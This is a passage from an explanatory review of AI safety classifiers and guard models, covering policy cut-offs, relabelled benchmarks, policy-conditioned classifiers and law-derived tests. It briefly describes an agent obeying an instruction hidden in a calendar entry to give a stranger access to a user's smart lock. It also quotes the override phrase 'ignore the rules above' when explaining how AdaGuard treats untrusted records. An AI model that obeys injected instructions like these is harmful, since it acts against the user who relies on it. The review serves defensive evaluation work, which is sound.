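| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, new cut-offs | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard, new cut-offs | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Qwen3Guard's strict mode scores 25 points higher than its loose mode when prompts are labeled under the strict rule, and 12 points lower when they are labeled under the loose rule. Only the labels changed between the two comparisons, so they caused the reversal. New cut-offs improved Qwen3Guard only slightly more than choosing the right mode did. With its new cut-off for the strict rule, Llama Guard 3 did no better than if it had flagged every prompt.

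Models have a similar problem with images. According to *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), they often recognise a risky image but don't reliably change their verdict when a different policy applies to it.

Ding and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard's F1 drops by 19.2% in relative terms, or 16 points, from the strict rule to the loose one. Some of that drop occurs because the share of unsafe items falls from 50% under the strict rule to 37.5% under the moderate rule and 25% under the loose one. If a guard model caught 85% of the unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones under every rule, its F1 would still fall from 85 to 81 to 74, because false alarms would make up more of its flags. Comparisons between systems under the same rule don't have this problem.

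The search for new cut-offs also failed at least once. On responses under the moderate rule, WildGuard had an F1 of 77.5 with its ordinary decisions and 54.5 with the new cut-off, the same score as flagging every response. An operator would have noticed this and kept the old setting, so the results with new cut-offs understate what some existing models can do.

### A score that measures severity

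Ding and colleagues trained their own model, FlexGuard, which gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100. An operator enforces a stricter rule by flagging items at a lower score. The default cut-offs are 20, 40 and 60.

To get training data, a language model read examples from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard's dataset and scored them using written descriptions of each tier. Sometimes its score contradicted the example's original label, so Ding and colleagues rescaled the scores:

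*final score = 0.4 × raw score, if the original label is safe*

*final score = 40 + 0.6 × raw score, if the original label is unsafe*

So an example with a raw score of 70 gets 28 if its dataset label is safe and 82 if the label is unsafe. This makes the scores agree somewhat better with human judgements, but it also builds the two datasets' boundaries between safe and unsafe into the scale.

Ding and colleagues then trained FlexGuard to imitate the scores and explain them. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded it for naming the right category and giving scores close to the target.

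They also trained simpler versions to find out which part of this helped. Each number is an F1 score for prompts.

| Training | Average of the three rules | Worst rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels, with new cut-offs | 64.3 | 59.5 |
| Scores generated from safe/unsafe labels | 64.6 | 51.9 |
| Rescaled severity scores | 77.9 | 72.3 |
| Full FlexGuard | 81.8 | 78.3 |

For the second version, Ding and colleagues drew random scores, mostly low for safe examples and mostly high for unsafe ones. The model learned to output a score, but these scores held no more information about severity than the original labels, and the average barely changed. Real severity scores raised the average by 13 points. An adjustable cut-off is therefore of limited use on a model that has learned only "safe" and "unsafe", even though such a model also outputs a number. More training data may partly compensate.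 Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba trained on over a million examples, averages 75.1 with new cut-offs.

FlexGuard has an advantage on FlexBench because its training scores and the benchmark's labels come from the same kind of severity descriptions. On five public prompt datasets with their original labels, it averages 84.0, the same as Qwen3Guard in loose mode. BingoGuard, another guard model that grades severity, averages 84.4. FlexGuard seems better at adapting to a change of rule than at recognising harm in general.

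FlexBench also tightens or loosens all its categories together, whereas real policies can differ on one category and agree on another. Ding and colleagues mention that the social network X allows consensual adult content with a label, while some Reddit communities restrict it, but both could still have the same rule on threats. FlexGuard outputs a category and a score, so an operator could set a separate cut-off for each category, but the experiments use one cut-off for all of them.

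### Relabelling nine datasets

If inconsistent labels were the main problem, putting many datasets under one taxonomy should solve most of it. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* tried this with GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 items from nine datasets. The researchers merged overlapping categories from existing taxonomies into 19, then combined those that often appeared together, such as hate speech and discrimination, leaving 15. Three language models labeled the items, and people settled the labels of the 12,327 (38%) on which the models didn't fully agree. That percentage overstates the disagreement about safety, because full agreement required the same categories as well as the same verdict.

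The researchers tested guard models on GuardZoo, then trained them on part of the data and tested them again. They kept ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset out of training. The table shows F1 for detecting unsafe items.

| Guard model | Before training | After training | After training, on the two excluded datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9 | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.6 | 90.9 | 65.6 |
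| Qwen3Guard 4B | 79.0 | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.2 | 91.3 | 36.9 |

The four models were up to 10 points apart before training and within one point afterwards. Most of the original gap therefore probably reflected what each developer had taught its model to flag, rather than how capable the models were.

The last column shows that relabelling with a shared taxonomy wasn't enough for the models to recognise the same harms in text from a new source. The excluded datasets were labelled with the same taxonomy and procedure, yet F1 was 24 to 54 points lower on them. Unsafe items are rarer there, which lowers F1, but that can't explain the whole drop. The published accuracy and F1 scores together imply that between 15% and 24% of the excluded items are unsafe, and that Qwen3Guard 8B caught at most 35% of those unsafe items.

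The scores in the 90s in the middle column therefore combine two effects. The models learned the new definitions, and they also learned what the seven training datasets look like. Scoring the untrained models against both the old and the new labels would have isolated the first effect. The paper doesn't do this or report how many labels changed.

### Naming more categories

Nvidia tested whether a longer list of categories makes a guard model more accurate. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same Aegis 2.0 examples, with the same safe/unsafe labels, but changed the list in the instructions. The short list had the 12 core categories and put everything else under "Other". The long list also named the nine categories, such as malware and fraud, that Nvidia had built from its annotators' comments. Nvidia averaged each F1 score over three runs.

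| Instructions | OpenAI prompts | WildGuard prompts | WildGuard responses | XSTest responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.789 | 0.787 |
| Long list | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.771 | 0.847 | 0.803 |
| Short list, with refusals added | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.766 | 0.886 | 0.813 |
| Long list, with refusals added | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 |

The long list raised F1 on WildGuard's prompts from 0.816 to 0.833. *Aegis2.0* attributes this to the phishing, malware and unauthorised advice in WildGuard's data, which the core categories don't cover. That may be right, but a third version scored slightly higher, at 0.837, using only the core categories and a description of what each one allows and forbids. On OpenAI's prompts, the long list lowered F1 by 3 points.

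The advantage of finer categories also depended on the rest of the training data. When Nvidia added 5,200 examples of a chatbot declining harmful requests, the short list performed slightly better on average. The evidence that finer categories improve safe/unsafe decisions is therefore weak, although operators can still use them to see why a model blocked something.

The experiment changed only the names that the model saw. A malware request counted as unsafe under both lists, so the model with the short list still learned to flag it. A developer whose taxonomy really omits malware would label the same request safe, but Nvidia didn't test that case.

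Changing which part of a conversation the labels described had a much larger effect than changing the number of categories. Nvidia's annotators judged whole conversations, so an unsafe prompt followed by a polite refusal counted as unsafe. When Nvidia trained a model to judge responses using these labels, its F1 on WildGuard's responses was 0.51. Training on labels for the responses alone, which three language models supplied, raised F1 to at least 0.75.

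### WildGuard probes on other data

Guard models aren't the only classifiers affected. *Beyond Linear Probes* studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. The simplest kind averages the activations over all the words in a prompt and computes a weighted sum:

*s = w₀ + w · z*

Here z is the averaged activation, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant w₀. A higher s means the prompt is more likely to be harmful.

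The researchers trained several kinds of probes on WildGuard's data. The simple probes had F1 scores of 95 to 98 on examples held out from the training data, but 83 to 88 on WildGuard's official test set. GPT-4 generated most of the training data, while people labelled the test set. So even within one dataset and one taxonomy, changing who wrote and labelled the examples may lower F1 scores by 10 points or more.

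The probes' high recall and low precision on ToxicChat could be explained by WildGuard's labels being stricter than ToxicChat's. But precision also falls when unsafe items are rarer, and the GuardZoo results suggest they are rare in ToxicChat. If the false alarms are mostly mild cases with low scores, a higher cut-off would remove many of them.

### What a cut-off can repair

Adjusting the cut-off can largely correct a threshold difference if the classifier's score tracks severity, but it can't make up for a missing category. In the invented example of two taxonomies, no cut-off recovered the 100 items in categories the classifier had never learned.

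*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* includes an example of such an item. A user asks an AI agent to look up a doctor's appointment, and the agent obeys an instruction hidden in the calendar entry to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock. The conversation contains no threat, insult or dangerous recipe, so a classifier trained on those harms would be unlikely to give it a high score. An operator could lower the cut-off enough to flag it, but would probably also flag many ordinary calendar requests.

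Adding the category means training on new examples, which can make a model worse at what it already does. When the researchers trained a single guard model on one new area of risk after another, it became worse at naming categories. They got better results by training a separate small model for each area and leaving the old ones unchanged. They still had to retrain the component that assigns each conversation to a small model, using a fifth of the data from every area.

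None of these experiments removed a category from the training labels and then tried to recover it by changing the cut-off, so the evidence on missing categories is less direct than the evidence on cut-offs. An operator can still look at the scores of the harmful items that a classifier missed. If most are just below the cut-off, lowering it may be enough. If they are scattered among the scores of harmless items, the classifier probably needs new labels.

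## Classifiers that read the policy each time they judge

A policy-conditioned classifier reads the operator's written policy along with each item it judges. This design is meant to let operators change their policy without the new labels and retraining usually required. A company entering a new country, for example, would write a new policy and keep the same model.

An ordinary guard model computes a verdict *f(x)* from an item *x* alone, while a policy-conditioned classifier computes *f(P, x)*, where *P* is the text of the policy. Supplying the policy works as a remedy only if the verdict actually depends on *P*.

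### From a replaceable list to a supplied document

The idea goes back to Llama Guard. In 2023, Inan and colleagues put its category list in the prompt, where an operator could replace it. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, count this as support for custom taxonomies, but this support is limited. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, operators can exempt a category, but structural changes require retraining. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, tested the later Llama Guard 3 with category lists from four unfamiliar datasets, and it named the right category only 6% of the time. They found that it could answer only in its own fixed format.

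Developers then tried having the model write out its reasoning before the verdict. Sreedhar and colleagues at Nvidia trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data, one with written reasoning and one with only the labels, and tested both on two collections of custom policies. On the collection that includes bans on financial and tax advice, reasoning raised F1 only from 87.1 to 87.6. On the other, where some policies contradict the training taxonomy (such as by allowing slurs in a game), it raised F1 from 81.8 to 88.2. Reasoning seems to help most when the right answer conflicts with the training labels.

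In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of general reasoning models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that it trained further to label text under a supplied policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says operators can download the weights, read the model's full reasoning, and set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for highly nuanced subjects, for developers who lack labelled examples of each risk, and for uses where speed matters less than good, explainable labels.

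Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time on OpenAI's internal multi-policy benchmark, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. Both figures are low, though a model that has to apply several policies has several chances to go wrong. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks. In outside tests, gpt-oss-safeguard came second on RabakBench but missed most of the unsafe items in Harsh and colleagues' test.

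Most of the 2026 models are attempts to make the method smaller and faster, or to extend it to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

### One judgement, step by step

Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that for each judgement, the policy becomes the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions. The model then reads the item, writes its reasoning and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

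*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for agents. Its model, also called AdaGuard, writes a short analysis and then lists every rule the agent broke, or gives a code for "none". The model receives the policy in its trusted instructions and the record of the agent's actions in a section marked as untrusted. If a document in the record contains the sentence "ignore the rules above", the model should treat that sentence as evidence and not obey it.

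Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to email a customer's contract to an outside accountant, and the assistant sends it. The policies below are invented and differ in one clause.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | The agent must not delete records. | The agent must not delete records. |
| Rule 2 | The agent must not send customer documents outside the company. | The agent must not send customer documents outside the company unless an employee asks. |
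| Reasoning | The agent deleted nothing. It sent a customer's contract to an outsider, which rule 2 forbids. | The agent deleted nothing. It sent a customer's contract to an outsider, but an employee had asked, so the exception applies. |
| Verdict | Violation of rule 2 | No violation |

The request, the email and the recipient are the same in both columns, so a model that gives the same verdict for both must be wrong about one of them. Feng and colleagues point out that even the choice of verb in a rule can change the verdict. If the email had failed to send, the agent would have broken a rule against trying to send the contract but not a rule against sending it.

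### Tests on unfamiliar policies

GSPR's developers trained it on 19 taxonomies containing 167 policies. They varied which of a taxonomy's categories appeared in the prompt so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed list. During reinforcement learning, the model received one reward for the right safe/unsafe verdict and another for the right category. Li and colleagues then tested it on four datasets whose policies were not in its training data. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

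| Model | Safe/unsafe | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 91.8 | 6.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89.0 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no guard training | 86.9 | 54.5 |
| GSPR, built on Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, no guard training | 92.7 | 76.5 |
| GSPR, built on Qwen3 8B | 93.1 | 79.9 |

The training greatly improved Qwen2.5 but added little to Qwen3, which could already apply an unfamiliar list fairly well. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the trained Qwen3 was slightly worse than the original at both tasks.

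Safe/unsafe accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier is using the policy it was given. Llama Guard 3 almost never named the right category, so it was probably making little use of the category lists it was given, yet its safe/unsafe verdicts were nearly as accurate as GSPR's. Most of what these datasets count as harmful must also be harmful by Llama Guard's own standards. One of the four datasets, HEx-PHI, contains only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Category accuracy is more informative, and neither version of GSPR reached 60% on HEx-PHI.

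A test from the gaming platform Roblox looks harder. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model and a test set of 2,872 exchanges, whose labels are 22 kinds of violation and "None". Some of the violations are unusual, such as directing users off the platform or breaking its rules on paid random items. Roblox's model had an F1 of 79.6, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4o, 55.5 for ShieldGemma and 3.5 for Llama Guard 3. Flagging everything would give 47.4.

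But Roblox had trained its model on examples of its own policy, about 174,000 of them, which it used language models to write. When it trained a version without them, F1 fell to 20.3, far below the score for flagging everything. That version still received the taxonomy with each item, so the text did not make up for the missing examples. The overall score is also a poor measure of performance on the rarest violations, because seven of the 22 kinds have five examples or fewer.

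Roblox's model outperformed its rivals on ToxicChat, an outside dataset, with an F1 of 79.1. On XSTest, which checks for excessive caution, it scored 86.4, below WildGuard's 94.4.

The image study, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, is a stricter test because it applies all five of its policies to the same pairs of images. Each pair has an unsafe picture and a copy edited to remove the harmful detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The table gives accuracy for policy 1, under which every image is safe, and F1 for the others.

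| Model | Policy 1 (most permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, no guard training | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| QwenGuard 7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |

Fine-tuning on the permissive policy produced a model that called every image safe, whatever policy it received. QwenGuard, a specialised image guard, scored 84.6 on the benchmark that matches its training data but did worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL under all five policies. In one case, it flagged a revolver in a museum-like display even though the policy explicitly allowed historical displays of guns. It had also lost some of its ability to follow instructions. When asked how many cars were coming and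 told to answer with a single letter, it produced a safety assessment of the street.

Reinforcement learning did less damage than ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers' best version on this test, trained on edited pairs of images, beat Qwen2.5-VL on three of the policies and lost on two. The test had only 124 images, so small differences between models could be chance, but the collapse after training on policy 1 was too large to be explained that way.

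Feng and colleagues built opposing cases into the training and test data for AdaGuard. Their dataset has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, with policies of one to 100 rules. In some examples, they changed the policy's permissions, thresholds or exceptions but kept the agent's actions the same, and in others they changed the actions but kept the policy. They also reordered and renumbered rules, which shouldn't affect whether the agent complied.

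| Model | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test set | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 0.6B | 82.6 | 51.4 |
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 |

DynaGuard's developers built DynaBench, a test made of user-defined rules, alongside their model. The specialised 8B models, AdaGuard and DynaGuard, each beat the other on data from their own developers. GPT-5.2, which comes from neither group, beat both on DynaBench. The smallest AdaGuard model did well on its own developers' test, but on DynaBench it was barely more accurate than always answering "no violation", which would be right 50.8% of the time. Feng and colleagues say that their DynaBench results don't establish transfer to new policies without further training.

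AdaGuard's 8B model also identified the complete set of broken rules in 77.1% of its own test cases. This is harder than detecting whether the agent broke any rule, and more useful to an operator who has to explain a decision.

### Whether verdicts follow the text

A classifier can score well on an unfamiliar policy without reading it. Suppose two policies agree on 900 of 1,000 items. A classifier that has perfectly learned one policy and ignores any policy text it receives will score 90% under the other, even though it gets all 100 disputed items wrong.

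*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this problem by taking items that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict 64% of the time, and 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply user-written policies, changed its verdict 36% of the time. It seems to have learned what violations usually look like, and to flag them even when no remaining rule forbids them. But DynaGuard-8B was better at detecting violations under the full policies, with an F1 of 56.6 compared with Qwen3-4B's 26.9.

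The policy did have some effect on the models. When the researchers deleted the entire list of rules, all three systems classified nearly everything as safe, and F1 fell below 6. One possible explanation is that having a policy makes these models check for violations in general, while individual clauses have a weaker effect.

Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the order should make no difference. Qwen3-4B with reasoning kept about the same accuracy, but its verdicts on individual items agreed across orderings only 89% of the time.

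Li, Zhao and Xiao then trained the Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), a 4-billion-parameter model, with a newly sampled and shuffled list of rules for each example. They tested it on a version of DynaBench with many shuffled policies and some deleted rules. LPG got 72.2% right, slightly more than DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. LPG's headline accuracy of 84.5% is higher because it averages this result with 96.9% on GuardSet-X, a dataset that also supplied some of its training examples. On PolicyGuardBench, which was new to LPG and tests whether web agents follow supplied policies, LPG had an F1 of 77.9, compared with 77.0 for DynaGuard-4B and 87.8 for GPT-4o.

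The UniGuard experiment raises doubts about what models learn from training on policies. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and records of agents' actions, then used them to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained the main version without custom policies, and for another version they added examples with policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set.

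| Benchmark | F1 without added policies | F1 with added policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.78 | 70.26 |
| DynaBench | 74.93 | 75.32 |
| ATBench | 66.40 | 66.54 |

The model's score on DynaBench hardly changed. It should have improved if the added examples had taught the model to apply policies in general, since DynaBench also consists of supplied rules. Pham and colleagues attribute the gain on PolicyGuardBench to the added policies coming from the same domain as the test. The lack of improvement on ATBench matters less, because that benchmark tests agent safety rather than custom policies. These results are a reason for caution about transfer, but they don't rule it out, since a larger model might learn more from the same examples.

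A better test would change one thing at a time and check whether the verdict responds correctly:

| Change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Delete or reverse the clause that decides the case | The verdict changes |
| Reorder, renumber or paraphrase the rules | The verdict stays the same |
| Add rules that don't apply | The verdict stays the same |
| Change the decisive fact and keep the policy | The verdict changes |

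The test items should include ordinary things that the policy forbids and apparently harmful things that it allows. Otherwise a model can do well by relying on the idea of harm it learned in training. Evaluators should also count a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A model that ignores the policy gives both versions of the office email the same verdict, so it scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but zero when scored by pairs.

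### What it costs to supply the policy

Reasoning takes time. Li, Zhao and Xiao ran each model on the same type of chip and measured how long it took to make one judgement on the altered DynaBench.

| Model | Accuracy | Milliseconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.1 | 227 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.5 | 242 |
| LPG-4B | 72.2 | 871 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 71.8 | 1,091 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 65.0 | 7,019 |

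LPG saves time by replacing most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps, four for the user's intent and six for the relevant rules. It learned these steps by imitating the internal states of a version that reasons in words. It writes out only the verdict and the numbers of the broken rules, so operators don't get an explanation. Across two benchmarks, it was about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with reasoning but roughly a third as fast as DynaGuard-4B. Written reasoning was 0.9 points more accurate than the ten steps.

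Shorter explanations are another way to save time. GSPR's Qwen3 version averaged 78 words per answer, compared with 371 for the original Qwen3. Sreedhar and colleagues cut the reasoning in their training data from about 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15, and F1 stayed at 84.1 on standard safety benchmarks but fell from 87.8 to 85.4 on custom policies. An operator who shortens the reasoning may therefore see no drop in performance until the policy changes.

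Hardware adds to the cost. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model page, the larger version fits on a single H100, an expensive data-center chip. A platform could reserve such a model for doubtful cases and let a small classifier handle the rest, but this works well only if the small classifier's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Pham and colleagues found that the average gap between DynaGuard-4B's confidence and its accuracy was 19 points on DynaBench and 46 on PolicyGuardBench. A confidence cut-off set under one policy may therefore send the wrong cases for review under another.

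The way an evaluator presents the policy can matter as much as the choice of model. Qwen3Guard 4B has an F1 of 70.4 on DynaBench in Pham and colleagues' paper and 3.7 in Feng and colleagues'. Feng and colleagues supplied the policy as context but kept the model's fixed safety taxonomy, so the model rarely flagged anything that only the custom rules forbade. Differences in set-up presumably explain most of the gap. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online safety nonprofit ROOST, covers how to write policy prompts and how long to make them. An operator who rewrites a policy for clarity should retest the model, even if the meaning of the rules hasn't changed.

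Long policies don't necessarily make a model less accurate. On its own test set, AdaGuard 8B was right in 88.4% of cases where the policy had 51 to 100 rules, close to its overall 89.5%. But some systems can't read policies that long. Feng and colleagues also tested Laya, a small decision model that can read only 512 tokens at a time, so its software cut off part of the input in every example from AdaGuard's test set. LPG's developers left out training examples longer than 800 tokens, counting the reasoning, so few of the remaining examples had long policies.

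Someone also has to write the policy, and a statute or national standard is rarely usable as it stands. For example, China's entry on harm to the national image has no definition, so if an operator pastes it into the prompt, the model's training will determine what counts. The operator would first have to write the missing definition, threshold and exceptions.

Other rules depend on facts the classifier doesn't have. Nandwana and colleagues give the example of dating content, which may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for users under 18. The rule is clear, but a model can apply it only if the operator supplies the user's age or writes a separate policy for each product. British offences that depend on the sender's intent are harder to judge, because often nobody can tell the classifier what the sender intended.

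Even a well-written policy needs testing before use. To find out whether the model follows the new policy, the operator needs people to label some examples under it, particularly cases where the old and new policies disagree. A few hundred examples may be enough, far fewer than it usually takes to train a classifier. If the model fails the test, the operator needs training data after all, as Roblox did.

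## Benchmarks built from laws, and whether benchmarks agree

An operator can also have a language model turn a statute into usable rules. *BabelSafe*, which first appeared in May 2026 as *ML-Bench*, did this for 17 official documents on AI from 13 jurisdictions and then generated benchmark items from the rules. The benchmark has about 51,000 items, of which about 31,000 are for training guard models and 20,000 are for testing them. The items cover 13 language settings, with Canadian French counted separately from French.

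### From a legal article to a test item

The researchers adapted a method that Kang and colleagues had used on industry policies:

1. GPT-5 read each article of a document separately and listed the conduct it prohibited.
2. A language model went through all the rules for one language, split the compound ones, merged duplicates and grouped the rest into risk categories. The text stayed in its original language throughout.
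3. For each rule, a model wrote requests that would break it. An automatic scoring step kept the ones that best represented the violation.
4. A model turned each of these unsafe "seed" queries into a safe one, changing as little as possible.
5. A model rewrote the unsafe seed queries as ordinary professional or bureaucratic questions, then wrote safe counterparts for these "refined" queries.
6. Five models from different companies judged whether each item broke its rule. The researchers kept an item only if at least four of the five gave the same verdict.

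To invent an example, suppose a rule forbids selling a high-risk AI system before it has passed a conformity assessment. An unsafe seed query might ask how to sell diagnostic software to German hospitals without the assessment, and its safe counterpart might ask which assessment the software needs. In the refined version of the unsafe query, a sales manager might ask for a schedule that delivers the software to hospitals in March and completes the assessment in June. A reader who didn't know the rule would probably see nothing dangerous in that request.

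The researchers checked several of these steps. They ran the extraction five more times in five languages, which preserved every category and 98.6% of the rules. Legal professionals compared samples of the rules with the original articles and gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5. Other annotators, ten per item, judged a sample of the test items. Individual verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time on average. Agreement was highest for seed queries, at 88.1%, and lowest for chatbot responses, at 72.6%, which the researchers had deliberately placed close to the legal boundary.

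The four-of-five rule makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes items where the law is hard to apply. A guard model could therefore do better on the benchmark than on real borderline cases.

Rerunning the extraction in one language at a time also couldn't show how much the result depends on the language. The Dutch and Italian rules both come only from the EU AI Act, yet the method produced 10 categories in Dutch and 13 in Italian. Two benchmarks built from the same law with the same method can therefore have different taxonomies.

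### What a score of 0.08 means

The table shows results for some of the guard models, including BabelGuard, which the researchers trained themselves.

| Guard model | Received the rule | Trained on this benchmark | F1, seed queries | F1, refined queries | Recall, refined queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | No | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | No | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
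| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | No | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | No | Yes | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| BabelGuard 7B | No | Yes | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| BabelGuard 7B | Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The models did different tasks on the refined queries, so the results don't show that popular guard models are almost useless under local law. With each item, gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard 7B received the one rule that the item might break, as did the five labelling models. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard received only the item and classified it by the general categories they had learned, with no information about which law was at issue.

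BabelGuard also had the advantage of training on items from the same pipeline, written for the same rules. This training seems to matter much more than access to the rule, because the 7B model still scored 0.88 when it wasn't given the rule. The published error rates imply that about half of the refined queries are unsafe, and that BabelGuard 7B agreed with about 89% of the labels when it had the rule. Individual human annotators agreed with 82.8% of the labels on a sample of these queries. The model may have learned how the labelling models interpret the rules, which isn't necessarily how people interpret them.

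A test with held-out rules gives a better idea of what the rule text adds. The researchers removed a random 10% of the rules from training, along with all their examples, and tested BabelGuard 7B on items about those rules. Its F1 on refined queries was 0.69 without the text of the held-out rule and 0.82 with it, so the model used rules it hadn't trained on.

But even the 0.69 is far above Qwen3Guard's 0.08, although neither model had seen the rule. BabelGuard must have learned something from the examples for other rules that helped with this one. It may have learned what breaking an AI regulation generally looks like, or it may have picked up on patterns in how the pipeline writes queries. For instance, the instructions for writing safe refined queries suggested asking for legal alternatives or asking why a practice is a problem. The researchers found no near-duplicates between the training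 and test sets, but that check wouldn't detect a shared style. They also say that applying an entirely new legal framework remains an open problem.

Scores fell sharply from the seed queries to the refined ones, even though both sets use the same rules. Qwen3Guard caught 44% of the unsafe seed queries but only 4% of the refined ones. Most of its failure on the refined set therefore comes from the professional disguise. Its score of 0.61 on the seed queries is a better, though still imperfect, measure of how well it handles rules taken from law.

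Many of the rules also cover things that content classifiers were never meant to judge. The German list has a category for conformity, CE marking and market access, and the Italian one has categories for registration and documentation, cooperation with authorities, and the independence of assessment bodies. *BabelSafe* tests such duties with scenarios in which someone tries to evade them, for example by skipping required monitoring. Llama Guard's list has a category for nonviolent crimes, but its developers had no particular reason to train it on administrative violations such as late filings. A low score on these items shows a difference in scope. The paper also cautions that its results concern whether a text conflicts with a rule, not whether a company meets its legal obligations.

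Some of the source documents aren't binding law. The rules for English come from NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which has since been revoked. The Brazilian and Turkish rules come from proposed legislation, and the Saudi rules come from guidelines and ethical principles.

### China's question banks

China's regulatory test is the closest thing to a benchmark with legal force. The 2025 standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China describes three banks of questions that a company should write and use to test its own model.

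| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum per category | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each of 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 17 risks | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

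The 17 risks with the higher quota are the eight violations of "socialist core values" and the nine kinds of discrimination. The category quotas for the first bank add up to 1,130 questions, and three quarters of these are about those 17 risks. The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It should update all three banks at least once a month, and keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

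Only the 90% pass mark appears in the main text of the standard. The sizes, quotas and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". Even so, the appendix counts a service as non-compliant if it misses any of the expected results for model output, including the refusal rates. In the 2024 document, TC260 used the same numbers but put them in the main requirements. It also told companies to submit an assessment report when they filed their service with the authorities, signed by the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment.

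A company can't use this test to show that its model is safer than a competitor's. Each company writes its own questions and interprets the 31 risks itself, so scores of 93% at one company and 91% at another aren't comparable. This matters less to an official who only checks whether a service meets the minimum, but the official still relies on the company to write reasonable questions.

Guard models can also affect the result, because the software check may use a classification model. Suppose 16% of a chatbot's answers contain one of the 31 risks, and the classifier misses half of these but raises no false alarms. The software check would count 92% of the answers as acceptable, and the chatbot would pass that part of the test. The human check would probably catch the problem, since only about 84% of the answers in its sample would be acceptable.

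The refusal tests have an advantage over many research benchmarks, because a company can't pass them just by making its model more cautious. A model that refused everything would meet the 95% requirement but exceed the 5% limit. The samples are small enough, though, for luck to matter. If a model would refuse 93% of a large bank of questions it should refuse, it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching 95% on a random sample of 300 of them.

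### AIR-Bench and the refusal rate

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, combined official documents from several governments with company policies. It has 5,694 prompts covering the 314 risks in the AIR 2024 taxonomy, about 18 for each risk. Language models drafted the prompts and people edited them. The researchers also made versions in unusual dialects and versions that appealed to authority, for instance by citing "numerous cybersecurity experts".

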